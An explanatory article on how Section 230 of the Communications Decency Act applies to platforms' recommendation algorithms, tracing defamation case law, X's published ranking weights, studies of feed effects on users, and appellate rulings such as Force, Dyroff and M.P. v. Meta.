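# Section 230 and Responsibility for What Recommendation Algorithms Show

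## What Section 230 says and why Congress wrote it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is a U.S. law that limits the liability of online platforms for what other people post. Its central provision bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's words. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the person who wrote it, but usually not Facebook. Congress passed the provision when online services were largely bulletin boards, where every subscriber who opened a board could read the same messages.

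Large platforms now use software called a recommendation algorithm to select and order posts for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's choice to show a harmful post to someone who never looked for it, as well as its hosting of the post. Speakers also complain that platforms owe them a fair share of attention. Both disputes go back to a few phrases Congress wrote in 1996, which are easier to understand alongside the law it was trying to change.

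### Who answered for other people's words

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. It is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Many torts rest on a duty, which is a legal obligation to avoid harming others. In defamation, this duty also applies to people who repeat the statement, because every repetition counts as a new publication. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is therefore liable for it much as the reader is.

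Judges relaxed this rule for people further down the chain. O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, a federal appeals court opinion on Section 230, described three classes. Primary publishers, such as newspapers, faced strict liability, which means that a plaintiff did not have to prove they knew of the defamation. Secondary publishers, or distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, were liable only if they knew or had reason to know of it. Suppliers of equipment and facilities, a telephone company for instance, were not publishers at all. (The modern textbook definition of defamation does ask for at least negligence by the publisher, as the course readings in Software & Internet Law's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* point out, but judges in the internet cases went on calling the publisher's standard strict.)

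The distributor rule has a constitutional basis. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under such a law would stock only what he had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest.

Booksellers and others could be held liable for someone else's words once they knew about them. O'Scannlain describes the 1952 California case *Hellar v. Bianco*, in which someone had written a woman's telephone number and a sexual slur on the bathroom wall of a bar. Her husband called the bartender and demanded that he remove the writing. The bartender said he would when he got around to it. The appeals court said a jury should decide whether the owner had in effect republished the writing by keeping it up after learning of it.

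### CompuServe and Prodigy

In the early 1990s judges had to decide where an online service belonged in this scheme. A federal trial court in New York was the first to try, in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. One outside company managed its Journalism Forum, and another supplied the forum with a daily newsletter called Rumorville. The plaintiffs, who were launching a rival called Skuttlebut, said Rumorville had called their business a "new start-up scam" and had claimed that one of them was "bounced" from his previous job.

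CompuServe did not contest that the statements were defamatory but argued that it was a distributor. The firm behind Rumorville loaded each issue straight onto CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it before CompuServe had any chance to look at it. The court agreed, compared the service to an electronic library, and asked only whether CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so CompuServe won without a trial. In an early commentary, the digital-rights group EFF noted that the decision did not bind courts elsewhere but expected that it might become a model for them.

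Four years later a New York state trial judge reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a service with at least two million subscribers that marketed itself to families. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud and called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The brokerage was Jordan Belfort's, and *The Wolf of Wall Street* later dramatised it (Quartz, 2026). Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy and asked the judge to rule that Prodigy was a publisher.

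Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its boards. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that scanned every posting for offensive language before it appeared, and contracted "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines and could delete notes in an emergency. Its spokesman had also compared the company to a responsible newspaper. Prodigy replied that users posted 60,000 messages a day and that nobody could read them all, but Ain held that incomplete control was still editorial control. He reasoned that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to benefit from that control and had to accept the resulting liability.

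Together, the two rulings put a service that moderated its messages at greater legal risk than one that did not. If ten of those 60,000 daily messages were defamatory and the service's staff found and deleted nine, then by Ain's reasoning the service would be liable for the tenth, as a newspaper would be. A service that reviewed no messages would be liable for none of the ten, at least until somebody gave it reason to know about them.

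Ain had considered this objection. He agreed with *Cubby* that most bulletin boards should be treated like bookstores and libraries, and he thought the market would pay a service like Prodigy for its extra control and the added legal risk. That may have been too hopeful, and there was little chance to find out. Quartz writes that the brokerage won, but it won only the ruling on Prodigy's status. According to press headlines collected by the Digital Media Law Project, Prodigy apologised and the firm dropped the suit. Ain had also noted that Congress was considering a bill that might override his decision. The bill became law on February 8, 1996.

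### The text

Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Decency Act through an amendment, which O'Scannlain calls the Cox-Wyden Amendment. The Act aimed mainly to keep sexual material away from children. The Supreme Court struck down its "harmful to minors" provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), but Section 230 survived and remains in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

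Section 230 opens with findings and policies that have differing aims. Congress wanted to keep the internet market free of federal and state regulation. It also wanted to "remove disincentives" for blocking and filtering technology, in response to *Stratton Oakmont*, and to encourage tools that "maximize user control" over what people receive.

The operative part of Section 230 is subsection (c). Paragraph (c)(1) protects anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service". If information comes from "another information content provider", a court may not treat them as "the publisher or speaker" of it. This protection has no good-faith condition and applies whether or not the platform moderates. Because it covers users, a person who runs a discussion page on someone else's website can also invoke it.

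Paragraph (c)(2)(A) shields a provider from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material that the provider considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It overlaps with (c)(1), because removing a post is also a publisher's decision. According to O'Scannlain, (c)(1) covers decisions to post, edit or remove content that came entirely from others, while (c)(2) also helps a platform that cannot use (c)(1) because it helped develop the content. Platforms also invoke (c)(2)(A) when speakers sue over deleted posts.

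Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The words "in part" mean that one post can have several content providers, and a platform that counts as one of them loses Section 230's protection for that post. Courts later developed the material contribution test to decide how much a platform must add to count as one.

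The definition in (f)(4) drew little notice in the bulletin-board cases but matters a good deal now. An interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", which Congress defined as a provider of software or tools that do any of several things, such as filter or screen content, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, or search, "subset, organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Congress plainly foresaw that the companies it was protecting would select and arrange other people's material, so a platform does not fall outside the statute merely because it does so. But (f)(4) defines who may claim protection, and does not establish that every act of picking or organizing is the act of a publisher. This matters because (c)(1) protects a company only against being treated as a publisher.

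Subsection (e) lists what the shield leaves alone:

- Federal criminal law applies in full, so a platform can face federal prosecution over material that a user supplied.
- Intellectual property law is unaffected, which keeps copyright claims outside Section 230.
- States may enforce laws that are consistent with the section, but nobody may bring a claim under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it.
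- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and similar state laws continue to apply.
- Since April 2018 the shield has not blocked certain civil claims and state criminal charges over sex trafficking. The protection for good-faith removal still holds against the civil claims.

Defamation, negligence and most other torts are matters of state law, so the third item is where the shield does most of its work.

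### Applying the test to one post

Lawyers commonly call this protection an immunity, a rule that frees a defendant from liability, or from the lawsuit itself, even where the plaintiff might otherwise win. O'Scannlain observed that (c)(1) never uses the word "immunity." He wrote that it works through a definition and protects a defendant only if (1) the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, (2) the plaintiff's state law claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and (3) the information at issue came from another content provider. He limited this test to state law claims because the case raised no federal ones.

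Suppose a user named Dana falsely writes on a social platform that Ruiz, a local baker, knowingly sells contaminated bread, and Ruiz sues the platform for defamation. The first part is met because the platform gives many users access to its servers. The second part depends on where the duty comes from. It is also met, because Ruiz is suing the platform for spreading a false statement and not taking it down, and only a publisher owes a duty of that kind. The third part is met because Dana wrote every word. Section 230 therefore shields the platform from the suit, though Ruiz can still sue Dana.

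Small changes to the facts can remove this protection. If a printed magazine republishes the post, the magazine fails the first part of the test because it is not an interactive computer service. If the platform's own staff add the headline "Baker poisons customers", the platform fails the third part for those words because it is their content provider.

The second part is the hardest to apply, as *Barnes* shows. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and strangers began turning up at her office expecting sex. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly. A company official finally said she would personally take the matter to the department responsible, but the profiles stayed up for about two more months. Barnes sued on two theories. The first was that Yahoo had undertaken to help and had done so carelessly. O'Scannlain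 held that Section 230 barred this claim because Yahoo had undertaken to remove content, which is "something publishers do", and relabeling the claim could not change that. The second was that Yahoo had broken a promise on which she relied. This claim survived because a duty to keep a promise comes from the promise and would bind even a company that published nothing.

The distinction is subtle, because Barnes wanted the same act from Yahoo under both theories. The court looked at the source of the obligation, and later plaintiffs have drafted their complaints with this in mind.

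*Barnes* reached the appeals court after Yahoo had won a motion to dismiss. In such a motion, a defendant asks the judge to end the case at the outset because the law gives no remedy even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. Platforms value Section 230's protection largely because it can end suits this early. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) says its main benefit is getting weak suits dismissed while they are still cheap.

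### When the platform has been told

Suppose Ruiz calls the platform and explains that Dana's post is false, but the platform leaves it up. Under the old law, a distributor in that position could be held liable, like the owner of the bar. *Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson 1997), the first major appeals court reading of Section 230, addressed whether this liability survived the statute's passage in 1996.

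On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran could not change the number because he used it for his business. AOL told him it would remove the post, but more appeared over the following days, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the message on air and urged listeners to call the number.

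Zeran accepted that AOL was not liable as a publisher. He argued that a distributor with notice was still liable, because Congress had used only the word "publisher" and defamation law gave "publisher" and "distributor" separate meanings. Wilkinson rejected this, writing that distributors are one kind of publisher, to whom the law applies a more lenient standard. A service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to leave the post up, edit it or withdraw it, and Section 230 protects that decision as part of a publisher's role.

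He also pointed to practical problems with liability upon notice, which would require a service to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment on it. Since the service could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would tend to delete any post that drew a complaint, whether or not the post was true. Screening would also become risky again, because a service that reviewed more posts would have more of the knowledge that could make it liable. This last argument connects the ruling to the problem *Stratton Oakmont* had created, and it is probably the strongest part of the opinion.

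The linguistic argument is more open to dispute. In the FindLaw article *Zeran v. AOL*, a critic thought the decision wrong on every ground, and found it ironic that Wilkinson had read a broad free-speech purpose into a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. That purpose does have some basis in the statute, whose findings praise the internet as a forum for diverse discourse. But if Congress wanted only to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, it could have kept the distributor rule, which had applied to bookshops for decades. O'Scannlain declined to settle the point in *Barnes*. He reasoned that because Section 230 does not mention defamation, that tort's subdivisions could not control what "publisher" meant.

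The burden of the rule falls on people like Zeran. Wilkinson stressed that whoever wrote the posts remained liable, but Zeran never sued that person and maintained that AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify them. Courts still followed the decision almost universally, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* calls it influential.

Courts still quote Wilkinson's description of a publisher's traditional functions: "deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content". These functions concern whether a post appears, when, and in what form, but not who sees it, which hardly mattered on a board that any subscriber could open. A platform's software, however, might send Dana's post to 5,000 of Ruiz's neighbours, none of whom follow Dana, because it predicts that they will react. A New York appeals court split over this kind of conduct in a case about the 2022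 mass shooting at a Buffalo grocery store. Lindley (2025), in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, held for the majority that any method of displaying content involves editorial judgment about what to show and where. The dissenting judges answered that using an algorithm to push different content to different people is not the sort of publishing decision the shield covers. Subsection (f) defines "Internet" and "information content provider" but not "publisher", and the text leaves open whether choosing whom to show a post to is part of publishing it.

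## How a platform decides what each user sees

The first social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now offer a feed in which a recommendation algorithm chooses the posts. It can leave out posts from accounts the user follows and add posts from strangers.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm, first in 2023 and then for a rebuilt system in January 2026. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the January release showed the architecture but left out the weights, the numbers that set how much each kind of user reaction counts. X published weights that August, along with a tool that shows users any labels that might limit their posts' reach. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, the company wanted people to be able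 to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". Facebook has kept its formula more secret, but *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes leaked documents indicating that the company also weighted emojis, videos and subject matter, and changed those weights over the years.

### Gathering the candidates

X calls its algorithmic feed For You. According to documentation that X (2026) published in May, when a user opens the feed, the system looks up the accounts the user follows and the user's recent likes, replies and other activity. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources.

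One source holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches posts from everyone else. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high total means the post resembles what this user has reacted to before, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates.

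Dana's post about Ruiz would reach the neighbours through this second source, because their past activity produced numbers that happened to match the post's.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted words. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the remaining pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 end up in the feed.

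### Predicting reactions and adding them up

A ranking model then estimates how the user would react to each candidate post. X built its model from Grok, a language model made by xAI. For each post, the model produces a set of probabilities. The May documentation lists fifteen, including the chances that the user will like, reply to, repost, linger on or report the post, or follow or mute its author. By August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model was making about sixty predictions. It assesses each post separately, so the predictions for one post do not depend on which others are competing with it.

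The system then multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Here P(action) is the predicted probability of one reaction, and Σ means the sum over all of them. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's analysis of the code, gave these approximate weights for August 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
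| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to reactions the post has already received. Some readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is usually tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. A 10% chance that a user will like a post adds 0.05 to its score, and a 1-in-5,000 chance that the same user will report it subtracts almost as much, about 0.047.

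X also keeps adjusting these numbers. Mick has tracked each release of the code, with the help of an AI model, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for "not interested" had risen from 43.2 to 55.72 in four steps.

### The example feed

A smaller invented feed makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its user is a teenager who has opened an app and searched for nothing. The platform predicts three reactions and scores each post as follows:

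Score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 10 × P(watch to end)

For a photo or an article, "watch to end" means staying on it for a set time. Three candidates are left: a friend's photo, a news item, and a video of a dangerous stunt.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(watch to end) | Score | Score if the last weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| News item | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.90 | 0.65 |
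| Dangerous-stunt video | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 4.92 | 0.87 |

The stunt video comes first by a wide margin, although the teenager is five times as likely to like the friend's photo. Nearly all of the video's score (4.50 of 4.92) comes from the prediction that the teenager will watch to the end. If the platform cuts the weight on that prediction from 10 to 1, the photo moves to first place, even though the posts and the predictions about the teenager are the same.

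The exact tipping point is a weight of 1.12, where the photo and the video tie. At anything higher, the video leads.

### Rules that apply after the score

The sum is rarely a post's final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X's August code makes afterward. The system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. If one author has several posts under consideration, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, to give newcomers some chance of an audience.

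X then selects 50 posts and checks them against visibility rules. Each rule can allow a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it, and the feed ends up with 35. The rules are much stricter for posts from authors the user doesn't follow, and following an author removes 26 of the checks. One reason is that X sets some of its spam detectors to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch innocent posts, and that mistake matters less when the user never asked for the post. Some rules serve other purposes, such as one that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law. The advertising software can then reorder the posts so that ads sit beside suitable ones.

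Suppose the teenager in the example feed follows the friend and the news outlet but not the stunt performer. X's discount for strangers' posts would cut the video's score from 4.92 to 3.69, and it would still rank first. To rank it below the news item, the platform would have to multiply its score by less than about 0.59. This would be a demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people or lower in a feed without removing it. The platform could instead write a rule that drops dangerous stunts from recommendations altogether. The video would still be on the performer's page, and followers could still receive it. A platform can therefore stop recommending a post but still host it, and X's separate rules for strangers' posts already work this way.

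### Which parts people decide

Nobody at the platform picked this video for this teenager. An employee may have set the weight of 10 before the video existed. The 0.45 is a prediction based on the past behaviour of the teenager and other users, and it will change as their behaviour changes. If the teenager watches the video to the end, the next search for candidates will probably return more videos like it.

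People still made the choices that turned the prediction into a first-place ranking. They chose the objective by deciding to count likes, replies and completed views but not, for example, whether the teenager would later be glad to have watched. They also set the weights, chose the data the model learned from, and decided which posts to exclude. X plays down these choices in its documentation: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be a fair account of how the model judges relevance, since it learns from users' histories without staff telling it what to look for, but someone had to choose the 0.75 discount and the penalty of 234 for a report.

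### What ranking does to the feed

Published code shows how a platform calculates a score, but it reveals much less about the effect on users. In 2023, Twitter's formula multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that this would not necessarily give those tweets two to four times the audience. Users' reactions to what they see affect later scores, so the final audience could be less than double or more than four times as large. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run a test.

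The newer system's code also reveals less about whether the platform favors particular users. Researcher Gregor Wiedemann said in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner, whereas a trained model now selects posts. If that model had learned a similar preference, the preference would be spread across many learned numbers and would not appear in any line of code.

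Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking by engagement with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit whose design they registered in advance. Engagement means measured reactions such as likes, replies and watch time. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and hostile material, though it may also have given people more of what they already agreed with.

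Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). The researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, then scored the posts in each person's For You feed and in the feed of accounts that person followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what provokes them, which the algorithm counts as interest.

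The 0.45 in the example feed is an estimate of what the teenager will do, but both studies found that people often say they want something else when asked directly. Neither study covered dangerous videos, so the size of the gap between what people do and what they say they want is unknown for those videos.

### What ranking does to people

For some years the best evidence suggested that ranking had little effect on people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change altered how much political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

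Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that this test, which switched the algorithm off, had come too late. The algorithm might already have led people to follow new accounts, which would stay in the feed after it was gone. Researchers would then have to test switching the algorithm on as well as off. They could do this on X in 2023 because users could choose between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and 24% of the participants were already using the chronological one.

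The team recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. It randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who did not.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
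|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), a small shift relative to the spread of their answers. Party loyalty and affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters) did not change in either group.

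A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%). The share of conservative posts was also higher, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%, but was larger than the conservative share in both feeds.

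The accounts people followed supported the researchers' suspicion. Participants who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. This probably explains a good part of the earlier result at Meta, though nobody has yet tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook or Instagram users.

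The results for switching the algorithm on rest on about 1,200 people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed earlier, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. X has also rebuilt its algorithm since 2023, so the political tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured may have grown, shrunk or disappeared.

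Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied only the position of certain political posts. For ten days, 1,256 consenting X users saw feeds that the researchers' software reordered as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the software moved them up for some participants and down for others. Greater exposure to these posts immediately increased sadness and anger. The reordering also affected polarization, which switching between whole feeds had not changed, perhaps because the reordering targeted the posts most likely to affect it.

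Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the weight in the example feed. The software moved selected posts up or down within X's own feed, and people's feelings changed, which is good evidence that the order itself can affect how people feel.

### From an average to one person

A lawsuit over a recommendation usually concerns harm to a particular person, but the experiments can't show how an algorithm affected any one individual. About 25% of people who switched X's algorithm on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Nobody can tell which people in the first group would have answered differently without the algorithm. The studies also measured opinions, feelings and online habits, not whether anyone got hurt.

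Rare injuries would be hard to detect even if researchers looked for them. Suppose the stunt video leads one viewer in 10,000 to copy it and end up in hospital. If a study showed it to 2,500 people and kept it from another 2,500, the expected number of injuries would be 0.25, and the researchers would almost certainly report no effect. If a platform showed the same video to 20 million people, about 2,000 of them would end up in hospital. An experiment that finds no average effect is therefore little help to a court deciding whether a feed is safe for everyone.

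The teenager might also have seen the stunt without the recommendation, for example because a friend sent it. X could study this better than outsiders can, since its code can withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs as a comparison group. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that percentage set to zero by default. Even that experiment would produce only an average. Evidence about one teenager would have to come from records of what the feed showed, what the teenager watched and what happened next, and a court would still have to decide whether the link was close enough to count as a legal cause.

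## The argument that ranking is publishing

Most federal appeals courts that have ruled on recommendations treat choosing who sees a post as part of publishing it. On this reading, Section 230 protects a platform when it ranks third-party content, just as it does when the platform hosts that content. Each regional appeals court's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its own region, so whether Section 230 protects ranking can depend on where a plaintiff sues.

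To win under this reading, a platform must show that the claim treats it as a publisher and that someone else supplied the content. Much of the law on who supplied the content comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a case about a website that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for a place to live.

### What a platform must add to lose the shield

Roommates.com matched people who had a room to rent with people who wanted one. Before joining, subscribers had to choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to say what they would accept in a roommate. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that housing law forbids a landlord or agent to ask such questions and that a website could not ask them either.

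In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, held that a website becomes a content provider if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by writing questions and requiring subscribers to answer them. It kept its Section 230 immunity for an open comment box, where subscribers could write whatever they liked, even though some wrote discriminatory comments.

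The court compared the site with an ordinary search engine. If someone types in "white roommate", the search engine supplies only a neutral tool, and any discrimination comes from the person using it. Platforms have relied on this idea of neutral tools ever since. But Roommates.com also lost the shield for its own search and email systems, which used subscribers' answers to decide who saw which listings. That was a form of curation, and it fell outside the shield because sorting people by those answers was the very thing the plaintiffs called illegal. (The company won in the end. In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws did not reach the choice of a roommate.)

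Two later cases, both described in the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), show the difference between developing content and publishing it. In the first, a marketing company called LeadClick counted as a developer of the fake news pages that advertisers were using to sell weight-loss products, because it had told the advertisers how to edit the pages, including their claims. In the second, dishonest locksmiths gave false locations to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, whose maps displayed them as pins. Some locksmiths supplied only a telephone area code, and the software picked the exact spot. The D.C. Circuit still held that the map companies had not developed the content, because their software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

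### Force and Dyroff

*Force* applied these ideas to a social media feed. The plaintiffs were victims, or relatives of victims, of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016 that killed four Americans and injured a fifth. They alleged that Hamas leaders openly kept Facebook pages, that Facebook's algorithms delivered Hamas posts to the attackers' newsfeeds, and that its friend suggestions introduced sympathizers to one another. They sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims seek damages from those who assist terrorist attacks.

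The plaintiffs argued that such "matchmaking" went beyond publishing. The Second Circuit disagreed, two to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Droney gave "publisher" its ordinary meaning, someone who makes things public. He reasoned that distributing information always matches speakers with audiences. A website recommends an article more strongly by putting it on the homepage than by burying it, he noted, and websites had long chosen content by a visitor's location or language. Facebook's algorithms might make more and better matches, but Droney thought it would turn the statute upside down if publishers lost protection by becoming especially good at publishing. He also found it irrelevant that software made the choices.

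The plaintiffs also argued that Facebook had helped develop the posts by making them more visible. Droney answered that Facebook had not edited the posts, and that its algorithms matched content to users by the same factors "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

A formula that is neutral in this sense can ignore a post's subject and still reliably favor some subjects. In the example feed, the platform applied the same formula to all three posts, and the stunt still came first. Droney left open whether Section 230 would protect a platform that boosted terrorist posts mainly because of their subject, since the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Facebook did this. But he added that Section 230 does not require platforms to treat all content alike, and that they can demote or block what they find objectionable.

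Platforms' lawyers now argue that Section 230 does not require platforms to be neutral. *Brief for Defendants-Respondents* (Shumsky, Willen and colleagues, 2026), which defended Meta, Google and others in the Buffalo case, quoted an earlier New York ruling that the statute does not distinguish between "neutral" and selective publishers. This fits the text better than the neutral-tools idea, because newspapers are publishers and nobody expects them to be neutral. Courts could still ask whether a platform is also a content provider, and the answer can depend on what its selection is designed to do.

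Three weeks after *Force*, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. The company ran Experience Project, a site where anonymous users joined groups to discuss their lives. Wesley Greer asked a heroin group where to buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida, and the site emailed him when someone updated the thread. He found a dealer through the site, bought heroin laced with fentanyl from him, and died the next day. His mother argued that the site had mined users' posts for information about them and used it to steer them toward groups like this one.

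The court held that the recommendations and email alerts helped users communicate with one another and were not themselves content. The site had treated the heroin group like any other group. Greer had gone looking for heroin, so *Dyroff* is an easier case for the platform than one about a teenager who searched for nothing. But the ruling did not depend on Greer's search, and the majority in *Force* expressly extended protection to content that users had not actively sought.

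### M.P. v. Meta

In June 2015, Dylann Roof murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, was in the church. She later sued Meta under the initials M.P., claiming negligence and a defective product. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted divisive content because such content held users' attention, and that the algorithm had fed Roof racist posts until he became violent. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Breckenridge, Stris and colleagues, 2025) asks the Supreme Court to review the Fourth Circuit's decision in the case and reprints that decision.

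The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, used a two-part test. A claim treats a platform as a publisher if it (1) bases liability on giving information to third parties and (2) does so because the information's content is improper. An earlier suit against Amazon did not meet the second condition, because the plaintiff complained about a defective product that Amazon had sold, not the words on its page. M.P. called Facebook's algorithm a product too, but the majority said she could not prove it dangerous without showing that it favored one kind of content over another.

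The judges compared ranking to newspaper editing, in which editors put the stories they expect to sell papers at the top of the front page. They reasoned that a newspaper is still a publisher when it seeks readers' attention, and so is a company that uses software to do the same. They also held that M.P.'s state claims would have failed even without Section 230, because she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused the murders.

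M.P.'s lawyers told the Supreme Court that the circuits were "intractably divided". They said the Third and Seventh Circuits supported their position, the Third because it had treated a platform's recommendations as the platform's own speech in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025), the Court declined to hear the case on October 6, 2025, ending the suit. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the circuits remain divided.

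### The statute's list and the need for order

*Force* and *M.P.* relied mainly on what publishers do. Google has added an argument based on subsection (f)(4), which includes tools that choose and organize content in its list of protected software. Google argues that Congress is unlikely to have described protected companies by these activities if it meant to let them be sued for doing them.

Critics answer that the list determines only who qualifies for immunity, and that Yahoo still had to face a claim over its promise to Cecilia Barnes. But that promise had nothing to do with organizing content, whereas a suit over ranking directly challenges one of the listed activities. Critics have a stronger argument based on the kinds of software listed, which include programs that run on a user's own computer. Congress may have been thinking of filters that parents would install, and the statute's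 stated aim of giving users more control supports that reading, but on balance the definition favors the platforms.

A further, practical argument is that no large service can display content without putting it in some order. The Fourth Circuit observed that Facebook would have little to show anyone if it did not direct users to other people's posts. Techdirt recalls that in the 2000s people complained of having too much to read and wanted better filters. Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its recommendations by 10%.

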